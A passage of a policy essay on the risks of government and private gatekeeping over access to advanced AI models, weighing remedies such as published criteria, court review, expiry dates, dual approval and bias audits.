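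Repeated attempts make an automated review easier to get past. Suppose an official wants to deny a critic some benefit, and each new wording of the justification has a 10% chance of passing the review. The official would succeed 27% of the time with three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 88% of the time with 20. In an older agency, the official might instead have to persuade five colleagues. If each had a 50% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 3% of the time, and anyone who refused might tell a journalist.

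Part of this carries over to access regimes. Peterson says that many kinds of standardised procedure can create a learnable boundary, with or without AI. For example, OpenAI requires users of its biology model to have governance that can prevent misuse. A government agency with a similar rule could find a fault in almost any critic's governance and fully document its reasons.

But the effect would probably be weaker. The danger Peterson describes comes from AI that can handle many kinds of cases with little effort per attempt, while an access regime mostly relies on people to judge a limited number of organisations. That could change if reviewers, who already struggle with the number of applications, hand the work to AI. His model is also theoretical, so it shows how such abuse could happen but not how often it does. In 2026 the government acted largely in the open and without settled criteria,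 so the model is more useful as a warning about what may follow if critics get the clear rules they want.

### Private gatekeepers

Some people object to the companies' power even if the government never interferes. Under a trusted access programme, a private firm chooses who may use the best tools to defend their systems. A hospital that Anthropic rejects, or that never hears of the programme, faces the same attackers as a bank that Anthropic accepts. The First Amendment restrains governments, so an applicant rejected for its opinions could not bring against Anthropic the claim that Anthropic won in San Francisco.

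Government involvement could make this worse. Just Security argues that the June order suits both the White House, which gains influence, and the leading developers, which gain protection from competitors. The order says agencies will design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Large companies can afford to do that more easily than a local water utility can.

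One advantage of private control over a single government list is that a security firm Anthropic wrongly rejects can apply to OpenAI. Two competitors are also less likely to share a grudge against a firm than two offices under the same president are. The advantage disappears if both companies need the government's approval for their partners, and it shrinks if only one developer has the capability, as was roughly the case when Anthropic first offered Mythos.

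This objection grows stronger the better a company's structure resists outsiders, because an unfair gatekeeper could stay in place longer. Voters can remove a government that misuses its list, but they cannot remove Anthropic's trustees or founders.

### What the remedies would cost

**Published criteria.** An applicant that met a published standard could show that officials had treated it unfairly. Peterson's argument suggests that the standards would also help officials disguise a biased decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for AI developers that would also suit a government. A named person would answer for each major decision, and the public would see a summary. The developer could withhold details only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record exists. This would make a restriction only slightly less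 durable, though its opponents would know exactly which wording to lobby against.

**Court review.** Anthropic's lawsuits show that judges can restrain a government, but they can also be slow and disagree with each other. Judge Lin issued a temporary order after 17 days but took 171 days to give a final ruling. At that pace, a final ruling on the suspension of Fable 5 would have come long after the suspension ended. The Washington court refused a temporary order because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

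Developers could also challenge a sound restriction in court, and a judge who suspended it during the case might allow an irreversible release. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the general restriction in force until a final judgment, while letting judges immediately order access for an applicant who was wrongly rejected.

The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president only a temporary power to restrict a model. A 30-day limit would still have allowed the 19-day suspension in June. It would prevent indefinite control only if the president could not reissue the order on the same facts. The center also suggests letting Congress override such decisions, but the president could veto the override.

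Putting an expiry date on the whole regime would reduce its durability much more. If Congress had a 70% chance of renewing it each time, the regime would have only a 34% chance of surviving three renewals (0.7³). A law could instead make the duty to vet users permanent and let only the emergency powers lapse. This would keep most of the durability, but a future government might face a new kind of danger after its emergency powers had expired.

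Requiring two bodies to decide on an application can protect against a biased official or make matters worse, depending on whether approval or rejection requires both to agree. Suppose each body wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate applicants and wrongly approves 10% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must approve | Legitimate applicants rejected | Dangerous applicants approved |
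|---|---|---|
| One body | 5% | 10% |
| Both bodies | 9.75% | 1% |
| Either body | 0.25% | 19% |

If both bodies must approve an applicant, either can shut out a critic, but if one approval is enough, an applicant needs only one lenient reviewer. A compromise would be to require both approvals but let rejected applicants appeal to a third body with access to the classified evidence. Since the president can now dismiss the heads of most federal agencies, at least one of the three bodies would have to sit outside the executive branch. Dividing power this way would also make the regime harder to repeal, even after someone had learned to abuse it.

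Of these remedies, a narrow law seems to sacrifice the least. Congress could specify the dangerous capabilities and the grounds for refusing a user, and give officials no power to demand favours from a developer or changes to its model's answers. Congress would have to keep the wording up to date. The holder of a golden share could also demand favours from the developer, and private threats would remain possible under any of the remedies.

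### How to tell caution from favouritism

Researchers could test for bias in decisions about users. An inspector could give reviewers copies of old applications, changing only the applicant's name and political connections. If reviewers approved 80% of the government's supporters and 60% of its critics, about 80 applications in each group would usually be enough to reveal the gap. This test would detect the kind of abuse Peterson describes, in which every rejection comes with a plausible written reason.

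Decisions about whole models are too rare for statistics, so the best evidence would come from publishing at least part of the framework before the next dispute. The security explanation would be much more convincing if officials then delayed models that crossed the framework's thresholds and cleared those that did not, regardless of who built them. Delaying a model from a company that had just criticised the president, while a rival released an equally capable one, would support the critics. The audits due under the White House accord may provide an early comparison if the six companies face the same standards and the results become public.

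A new administration would provide another test. If it used the same powers against different companies and refused to explain why, the problem would be the powers as well as the people who first held them. If it published its criteria and applied them evenly, that would be evidence against the view that a successor is bound to abuse the powers it inherits, though only weak evidence of how the next government would use them.

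The full appeals court's ruling could show whether courts can restore an old law to its original purpose. If the court rules that honest limits on use do not make a supplier a security risk, the government will still be able to use the 2018 act against saboteurs, but not against companies that disagree with the Pentagon. If it upholds the designation, only Congress or the Supreme Court can narrow the act, and any president will be able to use it in the same way.
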